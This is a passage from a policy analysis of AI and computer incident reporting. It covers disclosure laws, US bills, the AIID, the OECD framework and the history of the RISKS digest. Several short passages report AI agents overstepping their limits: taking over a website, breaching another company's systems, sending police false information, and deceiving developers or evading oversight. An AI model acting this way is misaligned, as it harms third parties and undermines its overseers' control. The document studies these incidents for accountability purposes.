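*Whose Risks Count?* found a similar result with a larger set of incidents and a different method, though both studies use the AIID and so are not fully independent. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of its 1,901 incidents. For half of the incidents, they had not warned of even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in their next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large. For example, when Alphabet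 changed its search algorithms in 2024, independent Turkish news outlets lost 60–80% of their traffic, and no filing before or after mentioned that type of risk.

Listed companies have a more specific duty for cyberattacks, and must report one within four business days of deciding that it is material. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using that rule as a model for AI, with guidance on which incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and major outages. This would probably produce more reports of expensive failures, but it would do little for the Turkish outlets, because their losses cost Alphabet's investors nothing.

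Private companies file no such reports, so the study left out 243 incidents. The companies it could not examine included some of the leading AI developers. Anthropic did not file for a stock market listing until October 2026.

### The case for compulsory and public reporting

If companies lose by reporting and gain nothing, a legal penalty for not reporting can give them a reason to do it. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends that governments require certain incidents to be reported to an independent outside body. In this hybrid system, voluntary reports and reports from the public would supplement the compulsory ones. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national database of AI incidents, an idea that several other research groups had also backed.

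Publication can also change behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after the operators had to put their safety records in financial filings. The records were already public on a regulator's website, so putting them in front of investors seems to have made the difference. Mines are a favourable case, though, because inspectors visit them and injured miners are easier to count than people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly.

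Car crash reporting is a closer comparison. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver-assistance or self-driving software was in use shortly before impact, and it publishes the data. According to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026), Tesla's own filings linked its software to three more crashes, which together killed seven people. An archive built from press reports would probably have picked up the crashes but could not have established that the software was on. The public data still had a large gap because Tesla had withheld its account of what the cars did.

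The same rules also made concealment expensive. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the company sent the regulator reports that left out the dragging. It later paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty, plus a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, whereas under a voluntary system it could have chosen not to report the crash.

Compulsory disclosures can still contain little useful information. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to warn of them whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings then became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. Disclosures about AI may be following the same pattern, since the share of S&P 500 companies naming it as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The Therac-25 accidents had already shown that requiring manufacturers to report achieves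 little if regulators cannot tell which ones are failing to do so.

A reporting system can combine compulsory and confidential reporting, as aviation does. Airlines cannot keep a crash private, and the public can read the investigators' report. A pilot who nearly caused a crash can report the incident in confidence. For AI, that would mean a duty to report serious harm publicly and a protected channel for near misses. So far, lawmakers have mostly created duties to report serious harm privately.

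### Reporting duties in December 2026

The main laws differ most in their triggers. The European duties come from the EU's AI Act and the American ones from two states.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No automatic publication |
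| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | No automatic publication |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
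| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | A new state office | Annual reports from that office |

The EU calls an AI system "high-risk" if it is used in a sensitive area such as hiring, credit or policing. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition could cover the kind of harm to ordinary people that the AIID records. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, so there is little evidence of how Article 73 works in practice.

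SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to "frontier" models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. A developer's loss of control over such a model counts as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an archive like the AIID cannot request them.

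New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call the Act an important step but object to defining its scope by the cost and computing power of training. A smaller model can do a lot of harm if somebody gives it tools and lets it act alone. Developers who release a model for anyone to download cannot see what happens to it, so Matias and Zhang want the duty to report to extend to the companies that deploy it. They warn that the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

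Congress could override both state laws. In June 2026, members of both parties proposed a federal framework that would allow this, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

#### Two bills in Congress

Congress has two competing models before it. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), which Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced on 18 June, follows the security model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, it would also support common definitions and a national database. McGregor welcomed the bill because it starts with voluntary reports but defines a broad range of terms, which leaves room to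 include safety incidents later.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make reporting compulsory. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, would give developers of the most capable models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to leaders in Congress. It would also decide which models the law covers, after consulting developers and others.

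Ross's voluntary bill has got further than Moran's, which went to a different committee in June. The House Science Committee approved Ross's bill and sent it to the full House (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The House Science Committee also approved an earlier version of Ross's bill in 2024, but it never became law.

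There is little sign of urgency. At a hearing on 2 December, members of a US House subcommittee suggested that existing legislation might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyber threats (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

#### The federal steps of October 2026

The executive branch moved faster. In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It announced this duty before anyone had settled how developers would meet it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

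The day after Michael's appointment, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but generally not if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

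This is much broader than SB 53, which usually requires a report only when there is an injury. It is also broader in one respect than the AIID, which requires at least an alleged harm or near harm. Under the practices, companies should also keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. An outside archive almost never gets that kind of evidence.

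Companies can report incidents and near misses to the three agencies, but they have nothing like the FAA's promise not to punish people who come forward. Hoefer points out that a useful report would describe what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know.

### Is disclosure punished?

Developers began publishing some of their own incidents in the autumn of 2026, which allows an early test of McGregor's argument. If he is right, we should expect disclosure to hurt the companies that do it.

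In early September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a serious incident report about agents that had taken over a little-used website. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the AI Act's definition, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Hennis, who works for a compliance consultancy, thinks filing may have been easier because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had signed, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission said it was examining the report and announced no enforcement action, although it can fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It did not say when the report had arrived. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before saying anything in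 public.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" AI behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that the company also introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which models act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight.

In October, Anthropic also reported several episodes in which models under test had acted on real systems outside the company. In one, a model sent false information to a police department in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months. Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic knew, so a deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, would not have shortened it. Such a deadline could even favour a company that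 monitors its systems less closely.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over 80 incidents in which the company allegedly lost control of its agents, including a breach of another AI company's systems in July. Lawyers advising developers on whether to publish their next incident will notice that the suit came two months after OpenAI began disclosing more.

The timing fits McGregor's argument but does not prove it. A company whose systems are broken into has its own evidence, so the July breach might have led to a suit whether or not OpenAI had been candid. California may also have objected to the incidents themselves, or to how long OpenAI took to reveal them. A fair test would be to check how the state learned of each of the 80 incidents. If many became known only because OpenAI volunteered them, other developers would have good reason to disclose less. If the state found most of them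 through victims or its own investigation, the lesson would be closer to that of the Cruise case, in which silence offered little protection.

Disclosure may also bring less visible benefits. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. The study concerns warnings made in advance, so it is only indirect evidence about admitting to an incident afterwards. Nobody can compare OpenAI and Anthropic with developers that had similar incidents and kept quiet, because those developers do not appear in the record.

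Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from badly secured test environments and that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. Thallam also argues that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime in response. If it does, Congress could copy the rule that keeps accident investigators' conclusions out of damages suits. Victims could still sue and regulators could still punish negligence, but a company's lawyers would have less reason to stop its engineers from writing down what went wrong.

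## Getting the record used

When a company's engineers do write down what went wrong, their account still has to reach someone who can act on it. Journalists and scholars can read and cite an archive, and officials can copy its categories into their rules, while the same failures keep happening. McGregor founded the AIID to reduce repeated failures, but such a reduction is much harder to demonstrate than citations or borrowed categories.

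### Who read RISKS

Neumann (2018) wrote in *Annual Report of the ACM Committee on Computers and Public Policy* that the forum involved "many tens or even hundreds of thousands of people". By 2024 Neumann said only that the readership was considerable and hard to estimate, and that few people unsubscribed. Nobody could count the readers, because people could read the digest through Usenet and mirror sites without subscribing.

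Neumann also thought RISKS was useful to teachers and developers, and that its long-time readers were "very savvy" about safety and security. They probably were, but people who already care about safety are the most likely to read such a digest for decades. By 2018, his book had gone through at least five printings and a Japanese translation, and used copies were selling for as little as one cent.

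The evidence that the AIID works as a teaching aid is slightly better. Richards and colleagues cite a study that used the database in an undergraduate machine learning course and found that students came to understand AI harms better and to see them as more urgent. The study does not show whether those students later built safer systems.

RISKS may have had more influence through the people around it. Steve Bellovin, a member of Neumann's committee, had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission and later joined an advisory council at the National Security Agency. Another member, Kevin Fu, won an award for raising security concerns with the people responsible for medical device safety. Neumann testified to a Senate committee in May 1998 about the weak security of government computers. It is hard to know how much of this to credit to RISKS, since Fu, for example, would presumably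 have worried about medical devices without it.

### The campaign over voting machines

Neumann followed voting machines longer than most other subjects. He kept adding cases about elections to his index after he stopped keeping the rest of it up to date.

His main concern was machines that kept votes only in electronic memory. If the software recorded a vote wrongly, a recount would produce the same wrong total. Days after the American elections of November 2002, Neumann (2002) asked in *Lynn Landes' analysis of the 2002 Elections from RISKS* whether voters had "any meaningful assurance" that the machines had recorded their votes correctly. As a remedy, many computer scientists favoured a paper record that the voter could check and officials could count by hand.

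By 2008 the ACM's American policy arm had formally endorsed paper trails, and David Dill of Stanford had started a foundation to campaign for them, according to *Shamos* (McCullagh, 2008). Michael Shamos, the computer scientist the article was about, thought paper trails were a bad idea. But the campaign largely succeeded, and nearly all American votes now leave a paper record.

RISKS probably helped, since it gave critics somewhere to publish and compare cases for years before most officials were interested. But the disputed presidential election of 2000 also made voting equipment a national issue, and researchers later showed that they could tamper with particular machines. In *The Problems and Potentials of Voting Systems*, Neumann (2004) gave Rebecca Mercuri much of the credit for the thinking on the subject at the time. She had spent 15 years criticising voting systems that nobody could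 audit.

### A browser flaw that somebody fixed

The clearest case of a repair following a RISKS item dates from early 1996. Netscape Navigator 2.0, then the leading web browser, could run applets, small Java programs that arrived with a web page. Drew Dean, Ed Felten and Dan Wallach of Princeton University found that a malicious applet could connect to any computer on the internet. If the user's machine was behind a firewall, the applet could also attack other machines behind that firewall, according to IEEE's *Java security not so hot?* (1996).

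Dean, Felten and Wallach circulated their finding of a Java security flaw in Netscape's browser on 18 February 1996, and it appeared in RISKS-17.77. David Hopwood reported another flaw in RISKS-17.83. On 22 March, after Netscape had fixed both in version 2.01, the three researchers told RISKS readers about a third in *Java/Netscape security flaw* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996). They had written an applet that used it to delete a file. They withheld the technical details and advised people to switch Java off until Netscape issued a fix.

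None of this proves that Netscape acted because of RISKS. The news was also spreading by other routes, since the CERT Coordination Center thanked the same three researchers in an advisory on Java, along with Netscape and Sun, the company that created Java. RISKS may only have added publicity, but Netscape would have had good reason to hurry when its customers were being told to switch off its newest feature.

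The case had several advantages that most RISKS items lacked. The researchers knew exactly what was wrong. One company could fix it and send the fix to everybody, and it had a reason to do so because it was competing for users. A report that a government payroll system had failed again, for unknown reasons, gave readers much less to act on.

### Neumann's verdict

Neumann did not think that his archive had stopped failures from recurring. In 2018 he complained that the problems in his 1995 book kept coming back and that people seemed to have ignored much of its advice. In 2024 he added that many of the risks in the book "have actually increased in frequency and impact". He wrote only one magazine column that year, partly because of surgery and a broken leg. He also said that there were few new risks to write about, apart from AI and misinformation, and that he was trying not to repeat himself.

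He wrote both reports for the ACM, which supported the forum, and he praised the forum's work warmly in them. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little the advice had achieved, so his assessment of the advice deserves more weight than his praise. The text-mining study of the RISKS archive also found that some types of risk recur.

Even so, his evidence does not fully support his verdict. The world had far more computers in 2024 than in 1995, so failures could have become more frequent even if each system had become safer. Neumann also could not see the failures that readers had avoided, because an engineer who read about a botched upgrade and tested the next one properly would have had nothing to report.

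If he was broadly right, RISKS's lack of authority cannot fully explain why, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates America's air accidents, cannot order anybody to change anything either. The board only makes recommendations, but it sends each one to a particular agency or company, and the Transportation Secretary has to reply within 90 days to those addressed to his department. Nobody had to reply to Neumann's advice, because it was addressed to everybody.

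Missing causes explain some of the rest, because a reader cannot copy a remedy from an account that does not say what went wrong. But engineers have known for decades that a new version of a program can bring down a working system, and companies still install upgrades without enough testing, since knowing the cause does not reduce the cost of testing.

Incentives probably matter more, because a company pays for extra testing itself, while its customers often bear much of the cost of a failure. Neumann seems to have had a similar view, since his June 2023 column on why computer-related risks are hard to remedy was about nontechnical issues.

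RISKS was also separate from its readers' daily work, so an engineer had to remember an item months or years later, when a similar design decision came up. A checklist or an automatic test would have been easier to use, but somebody would have had to go through thousands of stories to create it.

### From the AIID to the OECD's reporting form

The AIID has had more success with people who write rules. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that the AIID had helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which had in turn led to standards work at ETSI and ISO.

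The framework is essentially a form, meant to make reports from different countries comparable. To design it, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible items from four sources: the AIID, the OECD's own monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems, and its portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they thought essential. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory:

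- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system was related to the incident, for example as a direct cause or through human error;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster";
- the type of harm.

Having so few compulsory items makes a report easy to file, but it is surprising that the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed it are all optional. Without these, an official might be unable to tell whether two reports describe the same event, or to warn other users of the same product. The items an engineer would most want are also optional, such as whether the training data was involved, what the company did about the problem, and how to reproduce it. Countries that adopt the form can make more of it compulsory.

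McGregor's claim about the framework is fair. The AIID was one of the four sources, he was one of the contributing experts, and the OECD expected to learn from how the database's editors check submissions. But the OECD took only a way of describing incidents. Perset and colleagues state that they give no specific guidance on how to prevent or correct incidents, so a government could adopt the whole form without learning anything from the incidents in the AIID.

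### Standards, draft guidance and the press

In spring 2025, the OECD asked the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI to turn the framework into an international standard, and the committee agreed, according to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. Garris edits the draft standard, which has grown to 36 items and has a target date of October 2027. Its definition of an incident includes near misses, as the AIID's does but the OECD's does not. The standard will not specify who must report an incident, when, or to whom.

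The link to ETSI, a European standards organisation, is looser. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) sets out a short record that organisations can use to tell each other what incident data they hold and how to get it. A companion document adopts the OECD's structure for the incident reports themselves. But ETSI also drew on long experience of exchanging data about security flaws, and it had to consider the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. It lists the AIID and McGregor's original paper as background references, which nobody has to follow.

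The OECD's work may also affect how companies comply with that Act. In its draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission emphasises that it wants to align with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. If the final guidance keeps that aim, a volunteer database will have helped to shape reporting under a European law within a few years of its launch, an influence Neumann did not claim for RISKS.

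Press citations are weaker evidence of use. McGregor's list of achievements includes the *Guardian* article on deepfake fraud whose headline called an informal post on the AIID's blog a study. The article brought the database to a large audience but made the evidence seem stronger than it was.

### What developers worry about

A database can prevent failures only if it affects the people who build AI systems. Gao and colleagues studied developers who build software around AI models trained by others, now a common way to make an AI product. They analysed interviews with 16 developers, surveyed another 86, and compared the answers with 874 incidents downloaded from the AIID on 13 January 2025. Two researchers labelled the incidents with the concerns raised in the interviews. Their agreement on a trial batch was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.71).

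| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (of 5) | Share of AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Data used to adapt the model | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data storage and management | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
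| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Data used to train the original model | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

(An incident could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to irresponsible use, which scored lowest in the survey but featured in almost a third of incidents. The interviews give this some support, but the survey gives very little. Developers rated every concern as very important, with scores from only 4.21 to 4.56, and a difference of 0.03 between two concerns means almost nothing.

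The three concerns that developers rated highest are all about data, and they are rare in the AIID. The developers may still be right because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the database mostly records what users experience. A journalist can see that a chatbot gave a racist answer, but can seldom see that a badly chosen training set caused it. A developer who set priorities by counting AIID incidents would neglect data, even though bad data may have caused many of the unreliable or biased systems further up the table.

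The findings about practice help explain why publicity achieves so little. The developers knew about most of the risks but did little about them early on. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their systems for failures, but only five looked into a model's known problems before using it, and only three examined the data behind it. They complained of vague policies, unreliable methods and a shortage of time and money.

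Past incidents would be most useful when a developer is choosing a model, which is when these developers did least. Consulting a record of earlier failures is not among the 15 practices that Gao and colleagues identified. They recommend a practical checklist for developers, kept up to date and linked to specific remedies. This seems a better use of the AIID than trying to make developers more worried, since most are already worried.

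The sample has limits. Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people, and two of the interviews were not useful. Thirteen participants came from 667 invited users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the other five came from the researchers' own contacts. Few participants worked on systems that could kill somebody, so engineers in medicine or aviation may do better.

### Who answers for an AI failure

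Richards and colleagues look at what happens after an incident. They accept the criticism that press reports contain too little technical detail for engineers to learn from, and argue that the AIID is more useful as a record of who takes responsibility. For comparison, they mention a study of the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, but its author could draw on official investigations, which most AI incidents never get.

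Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the organisation responsible. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found 163 tagged reports, spread over 48 incidents. (They give the total as 64 in one place, but their other figures fit 163.) Only five of the tagged reports met the AIID's own definition of a response. Most of the others contained reactions from victims, campaigners or politicians, or comments a company made when a journalist asked.

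The five included a blog post by Microsoft about its chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages within a day, and a report by the operator of a security robot that had run into a toddler at a shopping centre. The organisations promised to learn and improve, but none explained what it had learned or what it would do differently.

Richards and colleagues also conclude that having an identifiable culprit does not make a response more likely. A single organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. That is 16 incidents out of 48, when about 22 would be expected, and the gap could easily be chance. Incidents in which nobody knew who was responsible made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. This difference is too large to be chance, but most of these cases were deepfakes, and the editors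 had tagged the public's reaction to them as a response. The figures therefore show that deepfakes cause an outcry, but they are little evidence of whether anybody took responsibility.

One of the deepfake cases did lead to political action. In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents organised meetings, and one of the girls and her mother went to Washington to lobby for a law. Two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images, and New Jersey committed to drafting one. The AIID has a detailed record of the case, with 21 tagged responses. But the legislators were reacting to the family, the other parents and the press, and would probably have done the same without the database.

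### How to test whether a database prevents failures

Nobody has yet shown that an AI incident database prevented a repeated failure. McGregor writes that the AIID's work has enabled thousands of researchers, educators and engineers "to build better and safer systems", but he doesn't describe any of those systems or any failure their makers avoided.

The simplest useful evidence that engineers use an incident database would be a dated design change that cites an incident number. Software companies already cite CVE numbers when they fix security flaws, so an outsider can match the fix to the report. If AI developers cited AIID numbers in the same way, a few dozen good examples would show that some engineers use the database, though not how many failures this prevented.

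To estimate that, researchers could recruit teams that are about to build similar products, such as customer service chatbots. They would give half of the teams, chosen at random, a short file of relevant incidents with a check for each. The other half would get general safety advice of the same length. The researchers would then count how many products in each group repeated a failure from the file. The number of products needed in each group is roughly:

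n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of products that repeat a failure without the file, p₂ is the share that do so with it, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the file cut repeats from 5% of products a year to 2.5%, the study would need about 900 products in each group, which is probably too many. But the researchers could hire testers to try to provoke the known failures before release. If the testers succeeded with 40% of the products in one group and 20% in the other, about 80 products in each group would be enough. The testers should not know which teams had received the file.

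Tracking whether a type of incident becomes rarer after the AIID publishes the first case would take less work, but it could easily give the wrong answer. Publicity about one failure makes journalists look for others, so the number of recorded repeats could rise even if fewer were happening. The researchers would need to count repeats using a separate source, such as insurance claims or companies' own logs.

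How soon a case is added also matters. The AIID added the case of the Kansas police lieutenant who monitored his estranged wife about four years after the press reported it. By then, the officer in Costa Mesa had pleaded guilty to something very similar. A California police chief who checked the database before buying the cameras would not have found the Kansas case.

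## Keeping an archive running for decades

Even a late entry can help the next police chief who is considering buying cameras, as long as somebody keeps the database online. Neumann ran RISKS for more than 40 years with very little money, but when he died nobody was ready to take over.

### What RISKS ran on

In the year to June 2018, Neumann spent many hours a week on the digest and its offshoots without pay. His employer, SRI, supplied computing and free disk space, and he used his own telephones. Lindsay Marshall volunteered to run the searchable archive at Newcastle University, with the university's approval, and Panix, an internet provider, donated the Usenet feed. The ACM covered the few remaining expenses. Neumann called the forum and its offshoots a "low-budget high-yield" part of the society's output.

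Lack of time limited the RISKS Digest much more than lack of money did. Neumann wrote in 2018 that he would have published more often if he had been less busy. As much as 90% of the e-mail in his RISKS mailbox was spam, even after filtering, so he asked contributors to put "notsp" in the subject line. Regular readers learned to do this, but an engineer writing in for the first time about a failure at work might not have known to, and the message could have gone unread.

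The ACM committee behind the forum had plenty of expertise, but its members reviewed columns and gave advice; they did not publish the forum's issues. Neumann had ten colleagues on the committee in 2018, and the same ten were still advising him in 2024. By then, Neumann reported, the ACM had turned the committee into a function of its Council, and his group continued mainly as a review board for the magazine column.

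Neumann's newsletter, *Software Engineering Notes*, was better able to continue without him than RISKS was. Will Tracz took over as editor in 1995, and by 2018 the newsletter had its fourth editor. It continued after its founder's death, and *In Memoriam* (Spafford and Garfinkel, 2026) recounted his career there. The newsletter belonged to an ACM special interest group that needed an editor, regardless of who filled the post. RISKS had no such post, and because Neumann had worked unpaid, his death left no salary or vacancy for a successor.

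### Fewer issues and an abandoned index

Neumann published less often as he got older:

| Period | Issues | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 1985 to January 1986 | 45 | About 90 |
| 1993 | Two to four a week | About 100 to 200 |
| July 2017 to June 2018 | 38 (30.36 to 30.73) | 38 |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 33 (34.03 to 34.35) | 33 |
| July 2024 to 12 April 2026 | 56 (34.36 to 34.91) | About 31 |

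These figures probably exaggerate the decline. Neumann said that by 2018 each issue tended to be much larger, because he had fewer free slots to put one together.

Issue numbers are still a better guide than the message counts in mailing-list archives. SecLists, a website that archives security mailing lists, shows 35 RISKS messages for the year to June 2018 and 58 for the year to June 2024 on its page *The RISKS Forum Mailing List*. A researcher relying on those counts would think that output had risen by two-thirds, but the number of issues had fallen.

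In his report for the year to June 2024, Neumann mentioned "some early signs of aging" as well as his surgery and broken leg. He was 91 and had just started a four-year research project for the Pentagon. He planned to continue with RISKS, "assuming everything goes as desired", and did not mention a deputy or a successor.

The strain showed in 2026. On 3 January, Neumann opened issue 34.82 of the RISKS Digest (2026) by announcing that he was back after a month off. He headed the contents of issue 34.86 "Some backlog awaits" in February and those of issue 34.91 "BACKLOGGED" in April. He still published ten issues in the first 100 days after his return, slightly faster than his recent average, so nobody could have predicted from the pace that the digest was about to stop.

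Neumann was also using a lot of ready-made material. Of the 27 items in the February and April issues, nine came from ACM TechNews, the society's press summary, and readers had forwarded most of the others from newspapers and websites. Two issues are too few to establish a trend, but summaries like these take much less editing than the long argument over the Swedish air crash article in 1996.

The index had fallen out of date long before. In January 2015 Neumann described its upkeep as "increasingly labor intensive" and warned that many recent cases were missing, though the same page still included a promise of updates at least quarterly. By 2018 he was adding only election cases and said the index had become "too difficult to maintain".

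A volunteer could keep up with each year's indexing. The last issues contained about 13 items each, so a year of 33 issues would contain about 430. If indexing an item took five minutes (a guess), a year's items would take about 36 hours. But a ten-year backlog would take about 360 hours, and few volunteers would want to start on it.

Neumann thought that the Newcastle site's search engine largely made up for the missing index. It does for a reader who knows which words to look for. But the index had a symbol for deaths, and without it a researcher who wants every fatal accident would have to search for "killed", "died", "fatal" and so on, discard the irrelevant results, and would still miss reports that used some other word.

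### After the last issue

Neumann died in hospital in Santa Clara, California, in May 2026, after a fall. Sources differ by a day on the date. The *New York Times* obituary gives Sunday 17 May, as do Spafford and Garfinkel; goodfellow (2026) forwarded the obituary to an internet history list as *Peter G. Neumann, Who Warned of Computer Security Risks, Dies at 93*. The RISKS mailing list later gave 16 May. *Peter G. Neumann has died* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026) passed on an announcement that Lauren Weinstein, a friend of Neumann's and a member of his committee, had sent at 7:33 that Sunday morning, California time. A death during the night would explain the disagreement, but most of the evidence supports the 17th.

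The obituary counted 3,195 issues of RISKS, or about 78 a year over its lifetime.

Marshall promised in a notice on the Newcastle site to keep it up "as long as I am able to maintain it" and could not say whether there would be any more issues of RISKS. He too had retired by 2024, so the main public archive now depends on a retired volunteer.

The news reached some readers slowly. On 17 June Kevin (2026), in *Risks Digest*, told a mailing list for safety engineers that he had only just learned of Neumann's death from Usenet. E-mail subscribers to RISKS heard nothing from the list itself until 25 August, a hundred days after 17 May. The message apologised for the delay and said that a group of Neumann's friends and fellow researchers was "exploring possible paths forward". No issue had followed by 10 September, and there seems to have been no public news of a successor since.

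The gap has already made the record less complete. RISKS would almost certainly have included the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, which the AI databases had good reason to leave out. Newspapers and the Federal Aviation Administration recorded the event, but no comparable archive is an obvious place to file it alongside 40 years of other computer failures.

### What the AI databases run on

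The AI Incident Database kept running when it moved from the Partnership on AI to the Responsible AI Collaborative. But its founder, Sean McGregor, stayed throughout, so how it would run without him is unknown. In June 2026 McGregor was the Collaborative's executive director and also held a fellowship at Harvard and a research post at another institute. His account of the database's first eight years ends with an appeal for donations.

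Other employers may also be supporting the work. When Paeth and colleagues published their lessons for editors in 2025, three of the five, including McGregor, listed UL Research Institutes, a non-profit that studies safety, as their affiliation. The other two listed the Collaborative, each alongside a university or a company. These affiliations suggest an arrangement like Neumann's at SRI, in which people with jobs elsewhere find time for an archive and could lose that time if they change employers or get busier. They don't show who paid for the hours spent editing.

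The AIID has more people than RISKS had, but it still depends heavily on a few prolific contributors. Losing one of them would not stop the database, but it might noticeably reduce the number of new incidents recorded, and outsiders could mistake the drop for a sign that AI had become safer.

A new editor of the AIID could at least learn from the public guide that its editors wrote and revise as technologies and harms change. Neumann published rules for contributors, but he chose between acceptable items largely by his own judgement. Anyone can also see the AIID's queue of submissions. Neumann kept his backlog in a mailbox, where anything he had not published by April 2026 presumably remains.

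Like Neumann, the AIID has had trouble keeping hand-assigned labels up to date. The old CSET and GMF labels are still useful, but readers who filter by them will miss most of the newer cases, as would readers who rely on Neumann's index.

AIAAIC is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the work Charlie Pownall or any other individual still does.

The OECD's monitor is automated, so it does not need volunteers to read the news. Member governments pay for the organisation behind it, so one person's death is unlikely to stop it. It could still stop if those governments lost interest or its news supplier, Event Registry, withdrew its service or raised its prices too far. The monitor also needs engineers to check the results whenever a model changes, which is usually harder to do as a hobby than reading the news.

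McGregor had hoped for a network of company and government databases, which would have made the loss of any one of them less serious, but no such network has developed.

### Copies, gaps and dead links

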